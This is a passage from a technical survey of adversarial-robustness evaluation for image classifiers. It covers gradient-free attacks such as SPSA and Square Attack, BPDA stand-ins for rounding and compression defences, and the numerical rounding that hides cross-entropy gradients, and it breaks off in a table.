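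Averaging SPSA's gradient estimate over $n$ directions divides its variance by $n$. If all $D$ entries of the gradient are about equally large, the signal-to-noise ratio in each entry is roughly $\sqrt{n/D}$. On a CIFAR-10 image, 16 directions then give the correct sign for about 53% of entries, barely better than chance, while 8,192 directions give it for about 95%. Using 8,192 directions requires 16,384 queries, more than the full finite-difference gradient, so SPSA saves queries only when a rough estimate is good enough.

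Uesato and colleagues tested how the number of directions SPSA uses per step affects its strength. They attacked an undefended ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet pictures with a perturbation budget of 2/255, for up to 300 steps. The network's accuracy was 29% with 256 directions, 21% with 512, 2% with 2,048 and 0% with 8,192. Because the network had no defence, the 29% was due only to the weakness of the attack.

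With 8,192 directions, SPSA broke defences on which backpropagation failed. A defence that compresses each image as a JPEG kept 15% accuracy on ImageNet against transferred examples, but 0% against SPSA. SPSA also reduced the CIFAR-10 accuracy of PixelDefend, which cleans images with a generative model, from 75% to 10%. These attacks could use up to 1.6 million queries per image, so Uesato and colleagues tested PixelDefend on only 100 images. They warned that a search using more computation might find more adversarial examples.

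### Random search and label-only attacks

Other attacks don't estimate a gradient at all. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, propose random changes to the image and keep the ones that help. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget, the attack works like this:

1. Add vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel of each stripe by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random.
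2. Pick a random square and reset the perturbation inside it to $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$, with one sign per colour channel.
3. Keep the change if it reduces the margin, which is the score of the true class minus the highest other score. Otherwise undo it.
4. Repeat with smaller and smaller squares until the model misclassifies the image or the queries run out.

Against an undefended ResNet-50 on ImageNet with $\epsilon = 0.05$, Square Attack took 73 queries on average and had a failure rate of 0.0%. It is also effective against masked gradients. Andriushchenko and colleagues used an $\ell_2$ budget of 2.5 to attack the network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on handwritten digits against $\ell_\infty$ attacks. PGD left the network with 69.2% accuracy after one run and 36.0% after 100 restarts, while a single run of Square Attack left it with 2.4%.

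They also proved that a variant of the search converges to a point where the gradient is zero. The proof ignores the perturbation budget and assumes a smooth loss, so it does not cover a model that rounds its inputs. *RobustBlack* adds that the attack's performance varies with the architecture and dataset, and that it may need many queries on complex images and be inefficient when the attacker wants a particular wrong label.

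Sometimes the attacker sees only the label. Most small changes do not affect the label, so a search that starts from the original image gets almost no feedback. Label-only attacks therefore often start from an image that the model already misclassifies and move it towards the original while keeping it misclassified. Khan and colleagues call this setting much harder for the attacker than one with scores. Label-only attacks are useful, though, when the scores carry no information. If a network is so confident that its probabilities round to exactly 0 and 1, an attack based on those probabilities gets no feedback until the label changes, but a label-only attack does not use them. The attack succeeds if the final image is within the allowed distance of the original, but an image that is still too far away may only mean that the attacker ran out of queries.

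### Transfer from a substitute model

If adversarial examples computed on a substitute lower a model's accuracy more than a white-box attack does, as with thermometer encoding, the white-box attack has failed. A small drop in accuracy is almost no evidence of robustness because, as Uesato and colleagues point out, a model with no robustness can score anywhere from zero to its clean accuracy under transfer, depending on how closely it resembles the substitute.

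Their example is the high-level guided denoiser, the ImageNet defence whose accuracy they reduced from 75% to 0%. It passes each image through a cleaning network before classifying it, and the 75% was measured on adversarial examples computed on the classifier alone. The cleaning network is fully differentiable, so ordinary PGD through both networks broke the defence. The original evaluation had attacked the wrong model, and no gradient had been masked. Adversarial examples computed on a substitute trained to imitate the whole defended model, including the cleaning step, are a fairer test.

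### What AutoAttack covers

*Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduced AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks, of which only Square Attack needs no gradient. Two of the others are versions of APGD. One uses cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss based on ratios of differences between class scores, which doesn't change if all the scores are multiplied by the same positive number. The remaining attack, FAB, uses gradients to look for the nearest point on the decision boundary.

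AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein chose diverse attacks because on some classifiers a particular attack fails dramatically while another works well. But if a defence masks the gradient thoroughly enough to stop the three gradient-based attacks, the AutoAttack score equals the score from Square Attack, which uses random search. Anything that defeats random search then also defeats AutoAttack, which is one reason to distrust AutoAttack scores on randomised purifiers.

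### Where these attacks fail

In the earlier example, a preprocessor rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels. If the levels are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, they are about 0.143 apart. A finite difference with $h = 0.001$ is exactly zero for a pixel unless its value lies within 0.001 of a point where the rounded value jumps to another level. If pixel values are evenly spread, only about 1.4% of pixels are that close. Yet a budget of 8/255 allows the attacker to push about 44% of the pixels across a jump.

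An attack that estimates gradients from small steps can fail completely against a defence that rounds its input. Suppose the defence rounds pixels to the ordinary 256 levels, which are 0.0039 apart. The original image is already on those levels, so if the attack shifts a pixel by 0.001, rounding restores its original value. Even SPSA, which shifts every pixel at once, then estimates a gradient of zero and never leaves the starting point. The step size has to be comparable to the gaps between levels. In the malware detector of Chaudhary and Doppalpudi, the formula for the coarsest setting rounds to multiples of 16, so any step smaller than 8 from a rounded value has no effect.

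Randomness interferes with these attacks because they compare outputs. If the measured loss has random noise with standard deviation $s$, the finite difference has noise of $s/(\sqrt{2}\,h)$. With $h = 0.001$, noise of 0.01 in the loss becomes noise of about 7 in the estimated slope. Averaging repeated queries helps, but reducing the noise tenfold takes a hundred times as many queries. In random search, one lucky draw can also make a poor candidate look good, and better candidates may then fail to beat its recorded loss.

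Khan and colleagues defended a model by adding noise to its output probabilities. The noise sharply reduced the success of ZOO, a black-box attack, even when the attacker averaged repeated queries and ran twice as many iterations. A white-box attacker overcame the same noise by averaging a small number of samples. This doesn't refute the defence, which was meant only for black-box attackers, but it shows that a black-box attack can fail on a model with no white-box robustness.

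High dimension slows every method. A 224 × 224 ImageNet image has 150,528 values, and by the estimate above, even 8,192 SPSA directions give the correct gradient sign for only about 59% of them. SPSA still broke the undefended ResNet-50 because a slight advantage adds up over many steps, but this may not be enough against a defended model.

### Smoothing the loss

A larger finite-difference step helps on a rounded input because it measures the overall trend of the loss instead of its slope at a point. Smoothing does this deliberately. It replaces the loss by its average over noisy copies of the input:

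$$\tilde L(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[L(x+\eta)\right], \qquad \eta \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Bumps much narrower than $\sigma$ average out. A staircase becomes a slope, because moving $x$ towards a jump increases the share of noisy copies that land beyond it. There are two formulas for the gradient of the smoothed loss:

$$\nabla \tilde L(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[\nabla L(x+\eta)\right] \quad\text{or}\quad \nabla \tilde L(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\left[L(x+\eta)\,\eta\right].$$

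Averaging ordinary gradients over noisy copies of an input correctly estimates the gradient of the smoothed loss only if the original loss has no jumps. On a staircase-shaped loss the average is zero, because the gradient is zero at every noisy copy. Estimating the gradient from loss values alone works on a staircase too, and natural evolution strategies (NES), a black-box method, is based on this approach. An evaluator can therefore average gradients when the loss is jagged, but has to use loss values when it is a staircase, which requires many queries.

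Eustratiadis, Gouk and colleagues (2022), in *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape*, modified PGD so that each step averages the gradients at several noisy copies of the current image. This smoothing also works on defences with no randomness, because it averages over nearby inputs, whereas EOT averages over the defence's random draws at a single input. On CIFAR-10, adding smoothing to 100-step PGD lowered the accuracy of k-winners-take-all from 48.2% to 30.7%. Against Anti-Adversaries, a defence that places an extra layer in front of the classifier, smoothing lowered accuracy from 43.6% to 25.9%. For random defences, they combined smoothing with EOT.

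The evaluator has to tune $\sigma$, because too small a value leaves the roughness and too large a value blurs away the weakness the attacker is looking for. The paper's bound on the sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of copies and grows with the square root of the number of pixels. The bound assumes a loss without jumps, so it doesn't strictly apply to k-winners-take-all, where the evidence that smoothing works is experimental.

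### A worked case: kernel machines

One evaluation of kernel machines shows both what a black-box check can reveal and how easily evaluators can overinterpret it. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, argue that kernel machines are more robust than neural networks even without adversarial training. A kernel machine scores an input by its similarity to each training example:

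$$f(x) = \sum_{i} \alpha_i\, K(x, x_i).$$

The weights $\alpha_i$ come from training. The similarity $K$ falls exponentially with distance for a Laplacian kernel and with squared distance for a Gaussian kernel. A random feature classifier approximates this sum with many random waves, which makes it faster on large datasets.

The main image results come from PGD and only one component of AutoAttack, APGD with cross-entropy. Both attacks follow the gradient, so the check for masking depended on SPSA. Yadav and colleagues used 16 random directions per estimate, or 32 for kernel logistic regression. They set the finite-difference step to $\epsilon/2$ but kept it between 0.0001 and 0.001, so it was 0.001 at every $\ell_\infty$ budget from 1/255 upwards. That step is reasonable for models that don't round their inputs, but the number of directions is a weakness. Most of the tests used 28 × 28 greyscale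 images, for which 16 directions give the correct gradient sign for only about 56% of the 784 pixels.

Yadav and colleagues found that SPSA was weaker than PGD on all the kernel machines and on the neural networks, and concluded that these models do not mask their gradients. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, a support vector machine with a Laplacian kernel kept 69.24% accuracy under SPSA at $\epsilon = 40/255$ and 11.37% under PGD. SPSA therefore missed adversarial examples that PGD found on at least 57% of the test images. This comparison is weak evidence against masking, because SPSA would still have been the weaker attack if masking had left PGD stuck at 60%. PGD's result at $\epsilon = 55/255$ is better evidence, because it reduced this machine's accuracy to 0.91%, which a badly masked gradient would rarely allow.

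The exception was the random feature classifier with a Laplacian kernel. On KMNIST with 50,000 features, one such classifier had a clean accuracy of 89.43%. At 8/255, its accuracy was 84.62% under PGD but only 30.12% under SPSA. At 55/255, the figures were 59.37% and 8.04%. Even a weak SPSA attack showed that the PGD scores were far too high. SPSA was not stronger than PGD against the ordinary kernel machines with a Laplacian kernel.

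Yadav and colleagues attribute the masking to the frequencies of the random waves. For the Laplacian kernel these come from a Cauchy distribution, which produces extreme values often, so some of the waves oscillate very fast. A wave $\cos(\omega x)$ never changes by more than 2, but its slope can be as large as $\omega$. Fast waves can therefore dominate the gradient while contributing little to the loss over a step of useful length. A finite difference suppresses them:

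$$\frac{\cos(\omega(x+\delta)) - \cos(\omega(x-\delta))}{2\delta} = -\omega \sin(\omega x)\cdot \frac{\sin(\omega\delta)}{\omega\delta}.$$

The last factor is close to 1 for slow waves and at most $1/(\omega\delta)$ for fast ones. This is consistent with their explanation, although they acknowledge they have not fully characterised the effect.

### When a weaker black-box attack is evidence

Authors often argue that there is no gradient masking because the black-box attack was weaker than PGD. This argument fails when the black-box attack is too weak to find the adversarial examples that PGD missed, as has happened with models that do mask their gradients. An evaluator who saw only the first two scores in each row of the table would have wrongly concluded that there was no masking.

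| Model | PGD | Weaker black-box attack | Stronger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier trained against $\ell_\infty$ attacks, $\ell_2$ budget of 2.0 (Andriushchenko and colleagues) | 79.6% | 87.6% (SimBA) | 16.7% (Square Attack) |
| k-winners-take-all, CIFAR-10 (Eustratiadis and colleagues) | 48.2% | 70.2% (ZOO) | 30.7% (smoothed PGD) |
| Anti-Adversaries, CIFAR-10 (Eustratiadis and colleagues) | 43.6% | 74.1% (ZOO) | 25.9% (smoothed PGD) |

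SimBA is a black-box attack that tries one direction at a time. Smoothing also made ZOO stronger, but k-winners-take-all still had 64.5% accuracy against the smoothed attack, well above its accuracy under plain PGD.

The argument is more convincing when the black-box attack almost matches PGD. Uesato and colleagues ran SPSA with 8,192 directions on a CIFAR-10 network trained with PGD. Accuracy was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded where PGD had failed on only 0.2% of images. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) used the same number of directions for 40 steps on another adversarially trained network and found 64.9% accuracy under SPSA and 61.1% under PGD. In its image-by-image comparison, the two attacks usually reached similar final losses, and SPSA rarely did better. Because SPSA does not use the network's gradient, such close agreement would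 be unlikely if that gradient had been misleading PGD.

An evaluator who uses this argument should therefore first show that the black-box attack works, by checking that it reduces the accuracy of an undefended model with inputs of the same size to near zero. If the defence may be rounding its inputs, the evaluator should try several step sizes, and if the defence gives varying outputs for the same input, the evaluator should repeat the queries. The planted adversarial examples of Zimmermann and colleagues are also a good test. If a black-box attack can't find an example known to exist, its failure to beat PGD is not good evidence that PGD works.

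## Operations with no useful derivative

Attacks that avoid the gradient need many queries and are often weak. If an evaluator can trace the lack of a useful gradient to one operation, such as a rounding step, it usually takes less computation to supply a derivative for that operation and use ordinary backpropagation for the rest of the network.

### One pixel through a rounding step

Take the preprocessor from the earlier examples, which rounds every pixel to one of eight brightness levels:

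$$g(x) = \frac{\mathrm{round}(7x)}{7}.$$

A pixel with value $x = 0.63$ gives $7x = 4.41$, which rounds to 4, so the classifier receives $4/7 \approx 0.571$. It receives the same value for every $x$ between 0.500 and 0.643, so the derivative at 0.63 is zero, and so is the pixel's entry in the gradient. But an attacker with a budget of 0.031 can raise the pixel to 0.661. Then $7x = 4.63$, which rounds to 5, and the classifier receives 0.714, an increase of 0.143.

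Most pixels are not so close to a jump. If pixel values are evenly spread, a rise of 0.031 pushes about 22% of them to the next level and leaves the rest unchanged. The average change in the output is $0.217 \times 0.143 = 0.031$, so rounding passes on the attacker's whole change on average, but in a few large jumps instead of many small shifts. The derivative doesn't reflect this because it depends only on the immediate surroundings of a point, which almost never contain a jump.

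Discrete encodings, which turn a pixel value into a string of bits, also lack a useful derivative, since each bit is constant except at its threshold. JPEG compression turns each block of 8 × 8 pixels into frequency coefficients, divides them by fixed constants and rounds the results. The other steps have useful derivatives, but the derivative of rounding is zero almost everywhere, so the chain rule gives a gradient of zero for the whole compression.

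Some defences replace parts of an image with the most similar items in a database. The output stays the same until a different item becomes the most similar, so the derivative is again zero. Other methods use the distance to the nearest items instead of the items themselves. That distance has a correct, nonzero derivative, but the derivative only describes changes small enough that the nearest items stay the same.

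### From the identity to BPDA

Athalye and colleagues start from the fact that most preprocessors return an image close to the one they receive, so $g(x) \approx x$. They therefore replace the derivative of $g$ with that of the identity function, which returns its input unchanged and whose Jacobian is the identity matrix. The chain rule then reduces to

$$\nabla_x L\big(f(g(x)), y\big) = J_g(x)^{\top}\,\nabla_z L\big(f(z), y\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)} \approx \nabla_z L\big(f(z), y\big)\Big|_{z=g(x)}.$$

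The attacker runs the real preprocessor on the current image, computes the classifier's gradient at the result, and applies that gradient to the unprocessed image. This is the straight-through estimator, which Bengio, Léonard and Courville proposed in 2013 for training networks whose units have discrete or random outputs.

Suppose the loss rises with the value the classifier receives, and the attack moves each pixel by 0.01 per step. The first step takes the example pixel from 0.63 to 0.64, and the classifier still receives 0.571. The second step takes it to 0.65, and the classifier now receives 0.714. An attack that used the real derivative, which is zero, would have left the pixel at 0.63.

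The general method, BPDA, applies to any layer $h$ without a useful derivative, wherever it sits in the network. The attacker finds a differentiable function $s$ with $s(u) \approx h(u)$, runs $h$ in the forward pass, and uses the derivative of $s$ in the backward pass:

$$\hat{\nabla}_u L = J_s(u)^{\top}\,\nabla_v L\,\Big|_{v=h(u)}.$$

The straight-through estimator is the special case $s(u) = u$. Athalye and colleagues point out that the method also works on differentiable layers if the stand-in's gradient is more useful than the real one.

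Because each step is only roughly right, BPDA often needs more iterations than ordinary PGD. A pixel may take several steps before the classifier's input changes, and it may then overshoot. If the loss at 0.714 decreases as the pixel value rises, the next step sends the example pixel back to 0.64 and the classifier receives 0.571 again. The attack should therefore keep the best point it finds.

With the real operation in the forward pass, the attacker computes the classifier's gradient at the image the classifier will receive. A bad stand-in can still misdirect a step, but the next step starts from the operation's true output again. If the attacker uses the stand-in $s$ in both passes, they attack a different model, $f(s(x))$. When $s$ is the identity, that model is the undefended classifier, and the attack is only a transfer from a substitute. Athalye and colleagues found that using the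 stand-in in both passes was many times less effective against thermometer encoding and completely ineffective against PixelDefend.

Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) show in *Keep It Real* how much the forward pass matters. They placed various image compressors in front of an ImageNet classifier and attacked with ten steps at $\epsilon = 4/255$. When the attack omitted JPEG compression, in effect using the identity in both passes, accuracy was 65.68%. When it used real JPEG in the forward pass and the identity only in the backward pass, accuracy was 18.70%.

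### Choosing the stand-in

For plain rounding, the choice of stand-in hardly matters if PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. The chain rule multiplies each pixel's gradient entry by the stand-in's slope at that pixel, and a positive slope doesn't change the sign, so the identity works as well as any other increasing function. The choice matters when the operation mixes pixels, when it gives several outputs per pixel, or when the attack uses the raw gradient.

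A smooth relaxation keeps the structure of the operation but softens its jumps. The evaluator has to decide how much to soften them. For the example pixel, one could replace the jump at 0.643 with an S-shaped curve of width $T$:

$$s(x) = 0.571 + 0.143\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{x - 0.643}{T}\right), \qquad \sigma(a) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-a}}.$$

With $T = 0.02$, the slope at 0.63 is about 1.6, which is useful. With $T = 0.0001$, the curve matches the real operation almost exactly, but its slope at 0.63 is below $10^{-50}$, which single-precision arithmetic stores as zero. A stand-in that copies the operation too closely therefore has no useful derivative either. It needs to follow the output's trend over a distance the attacker can use.

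For JPEG, Räber and colleagues used a smooth version of the compressor, as Shin and Song had done to break the JPEG defence in 2017. This version lowered accuracy to 8.72%, compared with 18.70% for the identity. JPEG mixes the pixels within each block, which the identity does not model.

When no formula is available, the evaluator can train a network to imitate the defence. Räber and colleagues trained a U-Net, a network that maps images to images, on the inputs and outputs of each compressor, including inputs with added noise. Using the U-Net's derivative in the backward pass cut accuracy under the JPEG defence to 5.19%. The U-Net attack ran for 100 steps and the other two attacks for ten, so the comparison overstates the U-Net's advantage.

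The all-or-nothing pulse of a spiking neuron is a step function, so people who train spiking neural networks already replace its derivative with a smooth surrogate. Attackers commonly reuse the same surrogate, but *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) reports that this can make an attack ineffective and give a false sense of security. That paper instead repeats each attack with several surrogates until one succeeds. *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) reports that gradients often vanish in existing attacks and proposes a surrogate that depends on each neuron's electrical potential.

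Simple comparisons usually reveal a poor stand-in. BPDA should do clearly better than an attack on the classifier alone, and if two stand-ins give very different accuracies, the higher one overstates the model's robustness. Another check is to replace the gradient with random noise. Räber and colleagues did this for Hyperprior, a learned compressor that supplies its own gradient. After 400 steps at 4/255, accuracy was 78.92% with the compressor's gradient and 79.22% with noise, so the gradient gave the attacker no useful information.

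### Thermometer encoding with ten levels

Buckman, Roy and colleagues (2018), in *Thermometer Encoding*, set out to make networks respond less linearly to their inputs, because an influential theory blamed adversarial examples on that linearity. Their encoding replaces each pixel value $x$ with $l$ bits. In the notation of Athalye and colleagues,

$$\tau(x)_k = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } x > k/l, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases} \qquad k = 1, \dots, l.$$

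With ten levels, $x = 0.66$ exceeds the thresholds 0.1 to 0.6 and gives the code 1111110000. (The *Thermometer Encoding* workshop paper of 2017 prints the reverse, 0000001111, which carries the same information.) For the backward pass, Athalye and colleagues replaced each bit with a ramp:

$$\hat\tau(x)_k = \min\big(\max(x - k/l,\, 0),\, 1\big).$$

At $x = 0.66$ the ten ramps have the values 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06, 0, 0, 0 and 0. Their paper states that rounding each value down gives the discrete code, but this is a slip. Rounding down would give all zeros for every pixel, because $x - k/l$ is always below 1. Rounding up gives the correct code, 1111110000. It also gives 1110000000 for $x = 0.33$, which matches the code printed in *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018), a paper that attacks the same defence through trained substitute models. The slip doesn't affect the attack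 as described, which runs the real encoding forwards and uses only the slopes of the ramps.

Those slopes are 1 for the first six bits and 0 for the last four, so the gradient for this pixel is

$$\hat\nabla_x L = \sum_{k=1}^{6} \frac{\partial L}{\partial \tau_k}.$$

This estimate is crude because the sum leaves out the seventh bit, which would switch on if the pixel rose far enough, and because the first five bits cannot change within a small budget. With ten levels and $\epsilon = 0.031$, this pixel can't change its code, because it can only move between 0.629 and 0.691. But most of the original experiments used 16 levels, which puts the thresholds 0.0625 apart. Each pixel can move across a range of 0.062, so about 99% of evenly spread pixels can flip at least one bit.

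Buckman and colleagues designed their own white-box attack, logit-space projected gradient ascent (LS-PGA). It gives each pixel a weighted blend of all the codes within the budget, adjusts the weights by gradient ascent, and picks a single code at the end. It therefore uses a relaxation in the forward pass too, and computes gradients at blended codes that no real image produces. On CIFAR-10 it ran for only seven steps.

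The workshop paper's results already contained two of the warning signs described earlier. On CIFAR-10, a thermometer network without adversarial training kept 48.50% accuracy under a one-step attack and 50.50% under LS-PGA, so the iterative attack was weaker. On a dataset of house numbers, an adversarially trained thermometer network kept 94.77% accuracy under LS-PGA but only 48.67% against adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network.

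With BPDA, Athalye and colleagues reduced the accuracy of the CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training from 50% to 1% at $\epsilon = 0.015$ and to 0% at $\epsilon = 0.031$. They reduced the adversarially trained version to 30%, below the 47% for adversarial training with ordinary pixel inputs, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust. They attribute this to the training, which used LS-PGA to generate its examples and so prepared the network only for a weak attack.

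### Image transformations

Another defence from the same conference relied on five transformations of the input. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested them on ImageNet:

- cropping and rescaling, with predictions averaged over 30 random crops
- reducing each colour value to three bits, which leaves eight levels as in the example above
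- JPEG compression at quality 75 out of 100
- total variance minimisation, which keeps a random half of the pixels and reconstructs the simplest image consistent with them
- image quilting, which rebuilds the picture from patches of 5 × 5 pixels, each chosen from the closest matches among a million patches of clean images

Guo and colleagues credited the strength of quilting and total variance minimisation to their "non-differentiable nature" and their randomness. The attacker in their main experiments knew the classifier but not the defence, and so computed adversarial examples on a network without the transformation. On these examples, the classifier labelled 30–40% of images correctly with quilting or total variance minimisation and 40–60% with averaged crops, compared with 76% on clean images. These figures measure transfer, so they don't establish how well the defences would resist an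 attacker who knew about the transformations.

Athalye and colleagues attacked each transformation separately. They replaced bit reduction and JPEG with the identity in the backward pass. They did the same for quilting and total variance minimisation, and added EOT to handle the randomness. Cropping and rescaling are differentiable, so attacking them required only EOT.

In the original paper, the best of these defences kept over 60% accuracy at the smallest perturbation budget, 1% of the image's Euclidean length. The new attack reduced accuracy to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen label every time. The identity works even for quilting, where no pixel of the output comes from the attacker's image, because each replacement patch resembles the patch it replaces, so changing a patch tends to bring in a replacement with a similar change. Athalye and colleagues say quilting may be stronger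 against an attacker who doesn't know exactly how it works, which would be a weaker threat model.

### A derivative that exists but misleads

In the case of local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), the software returns a nonzero gradient and the attack still fails. LID measures how quickly the distances from an input to its neighbours grow. If $r_i$ is the distance to the $i$-th nearest of a batch of clean examples, measured on a network's internal activations, then

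$$\mathrm{LID} = \frac{k}{\log(r_k/r_1) + \log(r_k/r_2) + \dots + \log(r_k/r_k)}.$$

Ma and colleagues found that adversarial examples from existing attacks had higher LID than normal images, and trained a detector on this difference. They then tried to evade the detector by adding a penalty for high LID to the attack's loss. The attack never succeeded, even with no limit on distortion.

Suppose $k = 2$ and the two nearest neighbours are at distances 1 and 2, with a third clean example at distance 2.1. LID is then 2.89. Following the gradient moves the input away from the second neighbour, which would lower LID to 1.44 if that neighbour's distance grew to 4 and it remained the second neighbour. But once its distance exceeds 2.1, the third example becomes the second neighbour. If that example and the nearest one stay where they are, LID falls only to 2.70. The gradient is correct at every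 point, but it does not account for the change of neighbours that limits the gain.

Athalye and colleagues concluded that following this gradient doesn't lead towards the best set of neighbours. They dropped the LID term instead of building a stand-in, and searched for adversarial examples that the classifier would mislabel with high confidence. At $\epsilon = 0.015$, these reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2%, and the detector accepted 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unmodified images. When a component gives a misleading gradient, it is worth checking whether the attack needs to pass through that component at all.

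### Learned compressors

Neural networks that learn to compress and reconstruct images have revived compression as a defence. Räber and colleagues tested several. Hyperprior and ELIC are designed to reproduce the original closely. HiFiC is also designed to make the result look realistic, and may add plausible texture in place of real texture it has discarded. CRDR's realism is adjustable. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet when images first pass through each compressor, at $\epsilon = 4/255$. For JPEG, "own gradient" means the gradient of the smooth version.

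| Compressor | No attack | Attack on the classifier alone | Compressor's own gradient | Identity backwards | U-Net backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperprior | 78.73% | 48.76% | 78.84% | 10.94% | 0.98% |
| JPEG | 70.30% | 65.68% | 8.72% | 18.70% | 5.19% |
| ELIC | 60.03% | 58.79% | 16.43% | 40.00% | 17.98% |
| HiFiC | 61.53% | 59.52% | 11.83% | 44.65% | 24.04% |
| CRDR, low realism | 46.02% | 44.92% | 16.30% | 39.36% | 28.96% |
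| CRDR, high realism | 61.72% | 59.80% | 35.88% | 56.36% | 47.62% |

No single method of getting a gradient was best for every compressor. An evaluator who relied on Hyperprior's own gradient would have reported that Hyperprior was a perfect defence, and one who used only the identity approximation would have overestimated HiFiC's robustness by more than 30 points.

Räber and colleagues' results support a weaker claim than their conclusion that realistic reconstructions are hard to attack for reasons other than gradient masking. The attacks in the table that used the compressors' own gradients ran for only ten steps. With 400 steps, on a sample of 5,000 images, accuracy behind high-realism CRDR fell to 19.22% at 4/255 and 6.46% at 8/255. Accuracy behind the low-realism version fell further, to 7.68% and 1.52%, so realism still helped.

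But CRDR partly masks its gradient. The loss surface was about six times as uneven with it as without it, and an attack at 16/255 left 7.98% accuracy when it used the U-Net's gradient, against 13.93% when it used the compressor's own. The unevenness was similar at both realism settings, which suggests that realism doesn't add to the masking. High-realism CRDR also lowered the accuracy of all eleven adversarially robust classifiers that Räber and colleagues combined it with, with and without an attack.

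They also retested a claim from their own earlier work that compressing an image repeatedly makes the defence stronger. With 50 rounds of JPEG and PGD through all 50 at 8/255, accuracy was 67.92%. Adversarial examples computed through a single round reduced the same defence's accuracy to 7.10%. When the examples were computed through 25 rounds and the defence used one, accuracy was 68.14%. Accuracy depended on how many rounds the attacker differentiated through, and hardly at all on how many the defender used. The attacker could replace the 50 rounds with one in both the forward and backward passes, probably because compressing an already compressed image changes it very little.

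### When the operation changes clean images

The identity worked best on Hyperprior and JPEG, the two compressors that reduced the classifier's accuracy least on clean images. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on maps of how various purifiers change a clean image. Simple filters and JPEG return nearly the same picture, so the identity approximates them fairly well. Diffusion purifiers, which use a generative model to remove noise, make large, structured changes even to a clean image.

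More precisely, the identity requires the output to change in the same way as the input when the attacker takes a step $\delta$ of realistic size:

$$g(x + \delta) - g(x) \approx \delta.$$

The identity can stand in for a preprocessor's derivative when small changes to the input produce similar changes in the output, even if the preprocessor alters clean images. If it adds a fixed pattern to every picture, for example, the identity is its exact derivative. A preprocessor that mirrors the picture also passes on every change in full, but the identity assigns each change to the wrong side. Large changes to clean images are therefore only a warning, and the evaluator can test the condition directly by adding small random perturbations and comparing the change in the output with the change in the input. The match need not be close, since the identity still works for rounding to eight levels, where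 random shifts of $\pm 0.031$ give a cosine similarity of only about 0.47.

In a similar test, Wang and colleagues added random noise to an image several times, averaged each purifier's output over repeated runs, and recorded how each pixel responded. At many pixels, the output always moved in the same direction, whether the noise had raised or lowered the input. The identity can't be right there, because under the identity, reversing the input change would reverse the output change. Their attack scores are less direct evidence, since they computed the adversarial examples on one substitute purifier and transferred them to the others.

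A better stand-in for these purifiers may be hard to find. *Towards Robust Defense against Customization via Protective Perturbation Resistant to Diffusion-based Purification* (2025) makes this point about BPDA in general terms. When Räber and colleagues used a U-Net as the stand-in for a diffusion purifier, the attack did not lower accuracy. They suspect that the U-Net couldn't capture how much the purifier's output varies from run to run.

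Evaluators still routinely use the identity. *PurSAMERE* (2026) uses it to attack a purifier that runs an iterative optimisation, and compensates for the approximate gradient by running up to 200 attack steps. Extra steps help if the errors vary from step to step and partly cancel, but not if the approximate gradient points the wrong way every time.

*Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) substitutes the identity's derivative for those of both its own diffusion-based defence and simpler audio transformations, and ranks its own defence first on one of the detectors it protects. If the identity approximates the simpler transformations better, as it does for images, the attack on them is stronger and the ranking favours the diffusion defence. To rule this out, the evaluator would have to show that the substitution works about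 equally well on every defence compared, for instance by checking how far it outperforms a random gradient on each.

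## Rounding error and faulty attack code

Even when every operation in a model has a useful derivative, limited numerical precision can round small gradient entries to zero, and a coding mistake can produce the derivative of the wrong function. Both can happen by accident, so an evaluator should check for them in every model, including undefended ones.

### How cross-entropy loses its gradient

Most gradient attacks try to raise the cross-entropy loss. The network gives each class $i$ a score $z_i$, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

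$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad L = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

Differentiating the last expression gives

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = \begin{cases} p_i - 1 & \text{if } i = y, \\ p_i & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

If the network is confident and correct, all these entries are close to zero. In exact arithmetic this wouldn't hinder PGD, which uses only signs, but a computer stores each number with limited precision.

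With two classes, let $\Delta$ be the true logit minus the other logit. Software normally subtracts the largest logit first to avoid overflow, so the sum in the softmax becomes $1 + e^{-\Delta}$. A 32-bit number has 24 significant binary digits, so the sum rounds to exactly 1 once $e^{-\Delta}$ falls below $2^{-24}$, at a gap of $24 \ln 2 \approx 16.6$. Beyond that gap, $p_y$ is exactly 1 and the true-class entry of the gradient is exactly 0.

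The other entry stays nonzero at much larger gaps, because a small number on its own keeps its precision. The smallest ordinary positive 32-bit number is $2^{-126}$, which $e^{-\Delta}$ reaches at a gap of about 87. Below it are the subnormal numbers, which have fewer significant digits, and $e^{-\Delta}$ rounds to zero at a gap of about 104. Some hardware and software settings flush subnormal numbers to zero for speed, which lowers the limit to about 87.

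| Logit gap | Exact size of both entries | True-class entry in 32-bit | Other entry in 32-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | about right | about right |
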